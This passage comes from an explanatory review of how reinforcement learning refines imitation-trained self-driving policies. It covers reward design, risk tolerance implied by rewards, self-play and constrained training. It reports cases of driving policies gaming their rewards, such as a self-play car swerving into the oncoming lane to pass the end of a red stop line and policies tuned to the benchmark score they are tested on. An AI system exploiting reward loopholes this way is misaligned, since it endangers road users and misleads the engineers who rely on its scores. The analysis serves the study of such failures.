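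| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and less than half as often as the clone. This is good evidence that even a crude safety reward helps where demonstrations are scarce. The reward could improve little in ordinary driving, and across all scenes MGAIL did slightly better, though only by about as much as results varied between training runs with different random seeds.

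The car also covered less ground, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. The reward gives no credit for moving forward, while staying away from other vehicles avoids a penalty. A car trained with soft actor-critic and no human data covered only 71% of the human distance, and adding imitation recovered a little over half of the shortfall. In another experiment, a small reward for progress restored much of the lost distance with little harm to safety, but a large one made performance worse.

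The researchers also sorted a sample of failures by type, 40 from each method:

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping something with the side of the car | 8 | 16 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaving the road | 2 | 8 |
| Collision after running a red light | 1 | 2 |
| Collision after entering the wrong lane or merging badly | 7 | 0 |
| Hit by a replayed vehicle after straying from the recorded drive | 15 | 6 |

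Clipping and leaving the road, which the reward penalises directly, make up a much smaller share of BC-SAC's failures. Lane failures rose from none to seven, which is hard to attribute to chance even in a sample this small. The reward has no term for lanes, but it can weaken any copied habit, including staying in lane, when breaking that habit earns more. For example, if the car can keep a full metre from a van by drifting into the next lane, drifting earns more reward, and only the copied habit of staying in lane counts against it.

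Red-light collisions didn't increase, which suggests the policy still stopped at red lights, but the table lists only violations that ended in a collision. A car that ran a red light or straddled two lanes without hitting anything counted as a success.

The 15 cases in the last row are hard to interpret. Some of these collisions wouldn't have happened on a real road, where the other driver could have braked. Others may come from the kind of hesitation that gets a car hit from behind.

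### Practice on reconstructed streets

BC-SAC received the positions of other road users as data, whereas the policy in RAD, a project of Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the company Horizon Robotics, drives from camera images. Gao and colleagues first trained it on 2,000 hours of human driving. They then picked 4,305 recordings of risky, dense traffic and used 3D Gaussian splatting to rebuild each as a scene made of many small coloured blobs, so that a computer could draw what the cameras would see from a new position. They used 3,968 of these scenes for further training and the other 337 for the closed-loop test. Other road users repeated their recorded movements (log replay).

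The reward penalises the car for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the recorded human driver's path, or pointing too far away from that driver's heading. Any of these ends the drive. The last two compare the car with the human, so the demonstrations shape even the reinforcement learning stage.

Varying the mixture of the two kinds of update gave these results:

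| Reinforcement-learning updates per imitation update | Collisions | Average distance from the human path, relative to imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 1.08 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 1.45 |

With the best mixture, the car collided in about 30 of the 337 scenes, compared with 77 for imitation only and 48 for reinforcement learning only. Gao and colleagues report a collision rate three times lower than that of other imitation-trained systems. A fairer comparison is with their own imitation-only policy, which collided about 2.6 times as often. They also chose the four-to-one ratio using results on the test scenes, so the final figure may make the system look slightly better than it is.

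More imitation can lead to fewer collisions than reinforcement learning alone, even though only reinforcement learning penalises collisions. Log replay may be one reason. The replayed traffic left room for the human driver, so the human's path is known to be free, but a car that departs from it may meet vehicles that won't make way. The results of removing parts of the reward are consistent with this. Removing the penalty for hitting moving road users took collisions back up to 23.8%, no better than imitation. But removing the penalty for departing from the human's path also raised collisions, to 15.1%, and removing the one for departing from the human's heading raised them to 16.6%. Some of the benefit of staying close to the human's driving may therefore disappear in traffic that reacts to the car.

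Average jerk along the direction of travel also rose, by 14% with the best mixture. The reward has no comfort term.

### An anchor that holds speed loosely

SimWAM, from Huazhong University and a research institute of the carmaker Dongfeng, follows the two-stage procedure closely. Zhao and colleagues started with a network that generates video and trained it to predict both the next few seconds of camera images and the human driver's path. They then froze a copy as the anchor and improved the path planner with GRPO, using a driving score as the reward.

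The penalty weights squared deviation from the anchor by 1 for sideways position, 1 for heading and 0.2 for position along the road. A deviation along the road must therefore be about 2.2 times as large as a sideways one to receive the same penalty, so the policy can change the car's speed more freely than its steering.

It makes some sense to hold the car more tightly to its sideways position than to its position along the road. A small sideways error can put the car into a kerb or another lane, while being a metre further back in the same lane rarely matters. But a full stop and a rolling stop differ almost entirely in position along the road. SimWAM's anchor therefore preserves the rolling stop less firmly than lane position, and a reward for stopping could change the habit fairly easily. PDMS, the score Zhao and colleagues use to report their main results, contains no such reward. It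 does reward progress, so the looser hold on speed makes it easier for training to move the car further from a full stop.

| PDMS and its parts | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.6 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Progress | 84.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| Time to collision | 95.8 | 96.1 | 100 |
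| PDMS | 90.3 | 91.9 | 94.8 |

After reinforcement learning, the car goes further and leaves the road less often, but it is no better at avoiding collisions. Zhao and colleagues say the reward corrects the copied policy's excessive caution, and the progress figures support this. The test is open-loop for the policy, so it can't show whether the less cautious car would cope with the consequences of its own driving.

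A second test, also open-loop, used Waymo's public set of unusual driving scenes, where the main score uses human raters' judgements of possible paths. On the test scenes, reinforcement learning raised the score from 7.77 to 7.84, and the average distance from the human path over five seconds hardly changed, from 2.69 to 2.68 metres. The paper also reports a rise from 7.99 to 8.29 on the validation scenes, which would put the system above the human drivers' 8.13, but the reinforcement learning trained on those same scenes, so the result is little evidence of how the system would do on new ones.

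### Rewarding the explanation as well as the path

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a policy that writes a short explanation before it plans, for example that it is slowing for a stop sign and will let the cars that arrived first go ahead. NVIDIA trained it on 80,000 hours of driving, then on 700,000 video clips with explanations. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the explanations, and a language model produced the rest. The human annotators also removed clips with illegal or unsafe driving, so people did judge the driving in that part of the data.

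The reinforcement-learning stage adds three kinds of reward:

- Another large model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation for that clip.
- A set of rules checks whether the planned motion matches the explanation, and gives 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
- A path term penalises distance from the human's path, collisions and jerk.

NVIDIA tested the stage on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters. The measurements are open-loop, on recorded clips.

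| Training | Distance from human path | Explanation grade | Motion matches explanation | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| + reward for the explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| + reward for matching it | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

In the second row, the explanations improved sharply, but the driving matched them less often. The reward at that point covered only the explanation. In the simple theory, the motion that went with each explanation should have stayed the same, but it got worse despite the KL penalty. Once NVIDIA also rewarded driving that matched the explanation, the match rate rose to 85%.

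The matching reward is an unusual way for a written rule to influence how the car drives. If the reference explanation for a clip is that the car stops at the sign, the first reward pushes the policy to write the same explanation, and the second pushes it to plan a path that stops. In an example from NVIDIA, the model trained only by imitation correctly explained that it would stop and then move off, but planned a path that stopped halfway and never resumed. After reinforcement learning, the path matched the explanation. The people and models that label the clips therefore help specify what the car should do. If they label a rolling stop as a stop, whether the path matches the label depends on how the rules define stopping.

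The full-sized system was also tested closed-loop in 75 difficult scenes with log replay. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a similar model without explanations. That comparison measures the value of explanations and doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so the evidence for this stage remains open-loop.

Zhao and colleagues found that the later Alpamayo 1.5 was on average 1.44 metres from the human path over four seconds, compared with 0.69 metres for SimWAM after imitation alone. This doesn't mean SimWAM drives better, because Alpamayo 1.5 easily led the released models in the closed-loop tests used for OPTED, which did not include SimWAM.

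### Drift

Lian and colleagues identify two problems with fine-tuning a copied policy. One is *policy drift*, in which training moves the policy away from what it had learned, sometimes until it drives worse than the original. The other is that the starting policy still limits how good the fine-tuned policy can become.

Drift can happen even when the optimum is harmless, because the formula treats each situation separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that improves the car's behaviour at junctions can therefore disturb its behaviour on motorways. The declining match between Alpamayo-R1's stated reasoning and its motion looks like an example of this.

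A KL penalty limits such damage only on average. Moving a policy from 99.5% rolling stops to 99% full stops produces a divergence of about 5.2 at each stop sign. If stop signs make up one situation in 10,000, this adds only 0.0005 to the average, too little for an engineer monitoring it to notice. This change is welcome, but a policy that no longer gave way in some rare situation would be just as hard to spot.

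Reinforcement learning can also lower the score it is meant to raise. SimWAM refines random noise into a path, much as a diffusion policy does, and its reinforcement learning adds more noise so that the policy tries different paths. When Zhao and colleagues added this noise only in the first two steps, PDMS fell from 90.3 to 89.3. With noise in the last three steps, it rose to 91.9. They attribute the drop to the later steps smoothing out the early noise, which leaves the sampled paths too similar for the reward to distinguish them usefully. GRPO may make this worse because it calculates advantages by dividing by the spread of scores within each group. When four paths score almost the same, trivial differences become advantages as large as those between a good path and a crash.

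Mixing imitation updates into reinforcement learning is one defence against drift, but Lian and colleagues object that the two objectives can pull the same network in opposite directions and leave it with a poor compromise. That can happen, and RAD's results with eight reinforcement-learning updates per imitation update show that the proportions matter. Still, all three of RAD's mixtures led to fewer collisions than either kind of training alone, which would be unlikely if the conflict were destructive.

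### The ceiling

Under a KL(policy‖anchor) penalty, the best policy multiplies each of the anchor's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so an action with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero. If no recorded driver ever stopped and the anchor had learned this perfectly, no finite reward could produce a stop. A KL(anchor‖policy) penalty would still allow stops. Even if the anchor always rolled, a reward advantage of 10β for stopping would give 90% full stops, provided that the policy ever tried one. Real networks rarely give any action exactly zero probability, but if training samples only a few paths per scene, it may never try an action with a probability of one in a million.

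Zhao and colleagues ran the same two stages with four different video networks:

| Video network | PDMS after imitation | PDMS after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 90.2 | 91.8 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 90.3 | 91.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 90.4 | 92.4 |

Reinforcement learning added between 1.6 and 2.2 points and left the ranking of the four policies unchanged. The weakest policy gained the most but was still the weakest afterwards. The drivers' habits probably aren't the main cause of the lasting differences, since all four policies copied the same drivers. Reinforcement learning adjusted only small components added to the path planner, so any weakness in a network's perception of the road after imitation remained.

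PaIR-Drive, which has separate imitation and reinforcement-learning branches, is meant to escape this ceiling. Lian and colleagues report a PDMS of up to 91.2 with learned starting paths. SimWAM reached 91.9 with ordinary two-stage training, a different network and fewer sensors, so separate branches are evidently not necessary for a score at that level. PaIR-Drive's score also still depends on the starting path. When it started from the recorded human's path on the same test set, it scored 95.5, more than four points higher than with learned paths, although reinforcement learning had improved the human's own score by only 0.8.

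## What does the reward leave unsaid, and how much of it must human driving supply?

Reinforcement learning improves a copied policy only in ways that the reward measures. The car has to learn the rest of its driving from the human drivers it copies, and that part can get worse during training. Under Waymo's BC-SAC, for example, the car got worse at staying in its lane.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. They devised eight checks for rewards. A reward is faulty if it fails any of the first four, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

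1. The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of for an outcome.
2. It scores one drive above another that people agree is better.
3. It accepts more risk than people would.
4. The trained policy behaves badly in a way that earns reward.
5. An outcome that matters is missing.
6. Two terms measure the same outcome.
7. The designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right.
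8. The publication leaves out part of the problem, such as the time step or what ends a drive.

At least 13 of the 19 reward functions rewarded or penalised particular ways of driving. One penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward function had used trial and error.

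The second check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher score. The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives one point per metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashes 500 metres into a one-kilometre trip scores about 501 points, while a parked car scores zero.

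Even when a reward covers the right outcomes, its designers must define each one. If progress means the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway gets as much reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer a cancellation to being left halfway. Obeying the law is even harder to define, because fines, court time and imprisonment have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money, as the US Department of Transportation did when it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

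### How many crashes would a reward accept?

The third check converts a reward into a crash rate. One of the rewards, from a 2018 study by Isele and colleagues, gives a car 1 point for crossing a junction, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that the crossing is 20 metres long and takes four seconds, and that a car that doesn't move runs out of time after 20 seconds.

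- A successful crossing earns 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway earns −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1.
- Staying put earns −100 × 0.01 = −1.

If p is the chance of getting across safely, driving and staying put earn the same on average when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. Under this reward it is better to set off than to wait as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts. At that rate it makes 5.06 successful crossings for each crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash, so it drives 5.56 × 20 metres, or 0.11 kilometres, per collision.

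The simulation's time limit affects how high a risk of crashing the car should accept to maximize its reward. At junctions with a blocked view, the study allowed 60 seconds, so staying put earns −3. If a crossing takes four seconds, setting off is worthwhile with up to a 35% chance of crashing.

The strictest of the nine rewards, from the 2019 system LeTS-Drive, allows one collision per kilometre. (The paper's printed return for a crash leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed, but the final figure is correct when that part is included.) Knox and colleagues estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. For drivers in general, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

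Matching even the San Francisco crash rate would mean one crash per 1.24 million crossings. For the junction reward to require this, the collision penalty would have to be about 2.2 million points instead of 10. With a penalty that large, a beginner that crashed once in a hundred crossings would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection to large penalties and answer that training can start from a policy that already drives well, or that the penalty can start small and grow as the policy improves. Besides teaching the car manners, copying human driving therefore provides a starting policy good enough to learn from a realistic collision penalty.

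### When a test score becomes the reward

PDMS passes the second check, since a collision scores 0 and a car that doesn't move scores 0.58. It does less well on the third. The patient left turn described earlier scores 0.83, while a bolder turn scores 1 if the gap is big enough and 0 if the car is hit. The two turns have the same expected score when the bolder one has a 17% chance of a collision, again about one in six.

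When PDMS is the reward, training applies that weighting of risk in every scene where the policy can't tell whether the gap is big enough. The penalty for departing from the anchor policy restrains the car only to the extent that the human drivers were cautious in similar scenes.

The reward does nothing to preserve behavior it omits. Stopping at red lights, for example, depends on the habit the car copied from human drivers, and reinforcement learning weakens that habit wherever driving on earns more reward for progress. The same happens with full stops at stop signs.

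Using the benchmark score as the reward also makes the test less informative. *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Chery, reports a score of 88.8 PDMS, up from 86.5 before the system's paths were refined. The refinement used PDMS as its reward, with a bonus for progress added in one stage. PDMS also affected the imitation stage, where a scene counted double if the policy's path had scored noticeably below the human's. The test scenes were new to the policy, so the gain doesn't come from memorising them. But the gain doesn't show whether the car improved at anything PDMS leaves out, or whether it learned to exploit traffic that repeats its recorded movements in both training and testing.

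Nearly half of the gain, 1.1 points, came from a step that changed only the headings along the path, not the positions. The new headings may help a real controller follow the path, or they may only suit the simulated controller that NAVSIM uses. Finding out which would require a different test.

### Adding the law

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, ran such a test. Their team, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, added two terms to PDMS:

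- Command following is 1 if the path ends close enough, measured sideways, to where the recorded driver's path ended, and 0 otherwise.
- Legality is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line, and 1 otherwise.

A simple rule computes the command-following score. For legality, the team used Qwen3.5, a large model that takes in images and text, to judge each path from the front camera's view. They then trained a much smaller model to predict all the scores. It matched the legality labels 97.6% of the time, but Qwen3.5 produced those labels, so the figure measures agreement with Qwen3.5 rather than with traffic law.

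The team tried the rewards on a policy that had first learned by imitation and tested it in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS, as predicted by the small model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDMS, computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| PDMS by rules, plus legality and command following | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

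The rise from 40.2 to 55.0 is good evidence for PDMS as a reward, because the policy improved on a test with a different formula. Adding terms for legality and command following raised the score by another 2.1 points. An increase is what one would expect, but this one is small and comes from a single comparison. Because the two terms were added at the same time, it is also unclear how much each contributed.

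Comfort fell by about two thirds under the PDMS reward and further with the new terms, even though PDMS includes a comfort term. Nearly every path on NAVSIM passes the comfort test, which is why Chen and colleagues left comfort out of their own benchmark. Because the term barely distinguishes one path from another, it did little to preserve the smoothness the policy had copied from its demonstrations.

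The legality term also has gaps. It deducts half a mark for crossing a solid line, even to get round a stopped van. It mainly covers red lights and solid lines, so it gives the car little or no reason to stop at a stop sign.

### Round the end of the red line

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the rewards they studied, perhaps because designers who work by trial and error notice when a policy exploits one and fix the formula. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) document a clear case in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies by *self-play*, reinforcement learning in which the other road users are copies of the policy being trained. The training map was of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policies in a real car.

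The researchers' reward deducts up to one point when a car crosses a red stop line, but in the simulator that line runs only across the lane entering the junction. They watched 110 traffic-light violations by one of their policies in CARLA, and in about 16% of them the car had swung into the oncoming lane, driven round the end of the line and entered the junction on red. The reward also penalises facing the wrong way along a lane, but by no more than about a quarter of a point per second, so two seconds in the oncoming lane would bring about half the penalty for crossing the line.

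Most of the other violations happened because CARLA and the training reward defined running a red light differently. CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction, even if the car has already crossed the stop line. The training reward didn't penalise that, so the policy never learned to avoid it.

The reward had no penalty for driving through a stop sign, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs. In CARLA, where the two are different, the researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations:

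- In 62%, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to give way to.
- In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

A policy that had never seen a human drive developed much the same habit as American drivers, stopping for traffic and otherwise driving on. Training without human demonstrations doesn't prevent rolling stops if the reward doesn't require a full stop.

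### Asking people to rate the driving

People can often recognise bad driving without being able to write a formula for it. Designers can therefore ask people to score or compare paths, train a network to predict their answers, and use its predictions as the reward. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how accurate a learned reward is without already knowing the true one, although their checks can still expose some of its faults.

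Waymo has published ratings of this kind in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes 4,021 recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or furniture in the road. For each recording, a rater finds the moment when the car must decide what to do. A prediction model generates up to 64 paths from there, software narrows these to about a dozen, and the rater picks three different paths, at least one of them good.

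Raters start each path at 10 points. They deduct 2 points each for being unsafe, breaking the law and reacting too late, and 1 point each for unnecessary braking and inefficiency. They can deduct more when a path has several faults. The ratings therefore cover two things that PDMS lacks, whether the car obeys the law and whether it reacts in time, but the relative sizes of the deductions are questionable. Without the discretionary deductions, a path that causes a collision scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and is inefficient.

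The raters judge only three paths, and a policy will usually plan a fourth. Waymo handles this with a formula instead of a learned reward. Around each rated path there is a zone of tolerance, and a plan inside it gets the full rating:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the larger of the plan's two distances from the rated path, sideways and along the road, each divided by its tolerance. The formula compares positions after three and five seconds, uses the best match among the three rated paths each time, and averages the two results. No plan scores below 4. At 40 kilometres per hour or more, the tolerance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road. A plan 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3, at that point. A plan 0.9 metres to the side scores 10, even if the difference makes the car hit a cyclist.

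The tolerance along the road is also too generous for stop signs. Suppose a car approaches one at 5 metres per second, and a rater gives 10 points to a path that brakes gently, stops for a second and moves off. A path that rolls through at 2 metres per second would be about 2 metres ahead of the rated path after three seconds and 4 metres ahead after five. The tolerances at the approach speed are 2.75 and 4.95 metres, so the rolling stop also scores 10. It would score 10 even if the rater had marked it down, because only the best match counts.

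Several teams have competed on this score. One entry, Poutine, used it as the reward in reinforcement learning and reached 7.99. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, reached 7.56, below the 7.74 of HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the target metric, but the entries also differed in their training data, so this conclusion is only partly established. Poutine's best result is on the formula it was trained to satisfy, which is the same problem CARE-Drive has.

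### Self-play with nine reward terms

Training a car without human driving is the clearest way to find out what human driving contributes. GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, learned entirely by self-play on artificial maps. Simulators of this type represent cars and lanes as simple shapes and can run hundreds of thousands of steps per second. Sisask and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW's main result as more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, defined as collisions or leaving the road.

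That is nearly four times the distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, but the two figures aren't comparable, because GIGAFLOW's policy received exact positions and every other road user in that test was a copy of it that drove the same way. Its results on CARLA are more informative because different software controlled the other traffic there. It scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes.

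GIGAFLOW used no human driving data, but people still had to specify how it should drive. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in its reward. The Tartu reward, which follows GIGAFLOW's closely, includes terms for waypoints, collisions, road edges, red lights, harsh acceleration, position in the lane, heading and keeping moving. A human demonstration shows how to handle most of these at once.

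The Tartu team also followed GIGAFLOW in drawing most of the weights at random for each simulated car and giving them to the policy as input. One car might be penalised heavily for a collision and another hardly at all, which gave the policy varied traffic to practise in. Before testing, somebody had to choose the weights that would determine how the car drove, and Sisask and colleagues set every one to its maximum.

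Similar reward terms evidently don't guarantee similar driving. The Tartu team's policies scored only 17 to 30 on the CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored over 90. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had never trained on CARLA's maps. The better policy roughly matched GIGAFLOW on collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, so most of the gap came from red lights, stop signs, leaving the road and failing to finish the route. GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights, although as far as the team could tell, it modelled them much as they did.

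### Thirty minutes of human driving

A policy trained by self-play can drive safely among copies of itself and still alarm other road users. For example, simulated cars can all pass one another on the left, which works as well as passing on the right. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unpredictable to people, and it keeps its cars' behaviour close to that of a large model of human traffic. *TerraZero* (2026), however, argues that imitation losses tie a policy to recorded behaviour and stop it from exploring anything better.

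Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving is needed. They used a deliberately crude reward, with only +1 for coming within two metres of a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They fitted anchor policies to different amounts of driving by Waymo's expert human drivers, from 10 minutes to 30 hours. They then trained a new policy from scratch through 20 billion steps of self-play, about 63 years of driving, with a KL(anchor‖policy) penalty in every situation the new policy reached. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

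The main test used log replay, with the policy driving one car. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination without leaving the road or being in a collision, whoever was at fault.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
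| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART, an imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Using 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of SMART, a model that had copied 52 days of human driving. SMART's success rate was low mainly because it didn't reach the destination. The anchor trained on the 30 minutes of data drove badly, succeeding in only 37% of scenes, but it evidently didn't need to drive well to give the policy a rough guide to how people behave.

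But with 30 minutes of data, the car left the road more than twice as often with the anchor as without it, and the overall success rate hardly changed. The anchor mostly replaced collisions with departures from the road. The argument for using it is that it prevented nearly all the severe at-fault collisions, those with a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, the level at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply. Without the anchor, 23.3% of the 213 at-fault collisions were severe, compared with 2.0% of 62 with it. That is about 50 severe collisions in 10,000 scenes without the anchor and one with it.

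The anchored car was also slower, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the unanchored car. The reward has no term for speed, but like most reinforcement learning, this training *discounts* later rewards, in this case by 1% per tenth of a second. Arriving after 3.8 seconds is therefore worth 0.68 points, and arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53. The difference is as large as the expected penalty for a 16% chance of an immediate collision. Engineers usually choose the discount to make learning easier, but here it also led the car to rush, which the human data partly corrected.

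The study doesn't show that half an hour of human driving is enough for a real car. Even the policy trained by self-play alone started from positions and destinations taken from recordings of real traffic. None of the policies received traffic lights as input, and no measure in the table depends on them. If rare situations take up 0.03% of driving time, as in Waymo's collection, 30 minutes of driving contains only about half a second of them.

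Log replay also cannot show how people would react to the car. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies against cars that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. They say that transfer to real roads remains an open question. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses a different part of the transfer problem. It uses self-play to train policies that drive from images, and a version of DAgger to reduce the practice they need. It reports that their skill carries over to real-world images after the perception system is lightly adapted. That would remove one obstacle to using such policies, but it doesn't show how people would respond to them.

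### When the car supplies its own examples

Waymo now has more recorded driving by its own software than by people. According to the company, a model called the Driver plans the car's movements, a Simulator generates situations for it to practise in, and a learned Critic evaluates how it drives. The Critic also flags poor behaviour in autonomous driving on real roads, and Waymo trains the Driver on better alternatives. A separate validation layer checks the Driver's plans while the car is moving.

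This resembles Ren and colleagues' repair of takeover logs, except that no person has to take the wheel. It can catch mistakes that a passenger wouldn't notice, and it works on the situations the Driver actually gets into. But the standard is now whatever the Critic has learned to flag, plus whatever criterion ranks one alternative above another, rather than human driving directly, as in behavioural cloning.

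Human judgement can still enter through ratings, written rules and the choice of examples for the Critic. Ratings may set a higher standard than demonstrations, since people often disapprove of driving that they do themselves. But ratings are also harder to tie to how people actually drive. Waymo's raters score paths from a prediction model, and the recordings in the public dataset mix manual and autonomous driving. The recorded paths' score of 8.13 on the dataset's validation scenes may therefore partly reflect Waymo's own software.

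A critic, like a reward, can miss some kinds of bad driving. If the Critic had learned from people who see nothing wrong with a rolling stop at an empty junction, it wouldn't flag one. The Driver's own rolling stops would then stay in the training data as examples of good driving, and more autonomous miles would only add to them.

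## How are safety constraints added to a trained driver?

A reward function can penalize bad driving, but training still favors bad driving whenever it gains more reward than the penalty takes away. If a developer wants the car to roll through no more than one stop sign in a hundred, it is more direct to set that limit and have training adjust the penalty to meet it. Developers can also add a *runtime check*, a separate component that inspects each planned path while the car is driving and can reject or replace it.

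### A limit instead of a price

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps two totals apart, the expected reward J_R and an expected cost J_C, which counts whatever the developer wants to limit. Training looks for the policy π that

maximises J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. The standard method, which Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, build on, turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the *multiplier*:

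L = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

1. With λ held fixed, training improves the policy's score on L.
2. Training then measures the cost. If it is above d, λ rises in proportion to the excess. If it is below d, λ falls, though never below zero.
3. The cycle repeats with the new λ.

Suppose an anchor policy rolls through 99.5% of stop signs, the KL(policy‖anchor) penalty has a weight of 0.1, and rolling earns 0.05 points more than stopping because the car gets further. For the trained car to stop fully at 99% of signs, the penalty for each roll must be 1.04 points, of which 0.99 offsets the KL penalty and 0.05 offsets the extra reward for rolling. An engineer who uses a fixed penalty has to find that figure by trial and error. If the engineer sets a 1% limit on rolling instead, training adjusts the penalty λ automatically until it reaches 1.04.

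Suppose someone raises the reward for progress, so that rolling through a stop sign earns 0.35 points more. With the fixed penalty of 1.04, the car starts rolling through about 17% of stop signs. With the limit, λ rises to 1.34 and the car still rolls through 1%.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) warns that the method is sensitive to the starting value of the multiplier λ and can oscillate. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the policy is already improving, so it overshoots. The car then becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the violations return.

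Girgis and colleagues found another problem when they combined the method with GRPO, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group of paths. Suppose the paths in a group differ only in whether they break the limit. If training adds the penalty to the reward before dividing, doubling λ doubles both the differences between scores and their spread, so it has no effect. They therefore standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. They report that this kept policies closer to their limits in a grid game, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with no loss of performance.

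### Why a limit on the average doesn't protect a single trip

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bound on the expected total cost doesn't guarantee safety at each moment. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 trips, and one trip in 10,000 passes a badly marked junction where the car always crashes. If it crashes nowhere else, the policy meets its limit, even though everyone who takes that route has a collision.

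A stricter limit is hard to enforce because violations are rare in training. A batch of 1,000 simulated trips will usually include no collisions, whether the true rate is one in a million trips or one in 10,000.

Some researchers instead give every situation its own multiplier, λ(s), which a network learns along with the policy. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a version called feasible actor-critic. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) adds such a multiplier to PPO for planning a car's motion and uses its value to estimate how safe the situation is. Where no action can keep the cost within the limit, the multiplier grows without bound, so the method treats any value above a set threshold as infinite. λ(s) would single out the bad junction, provided the network had enough training data from it to estimate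 the multiplier correctly.

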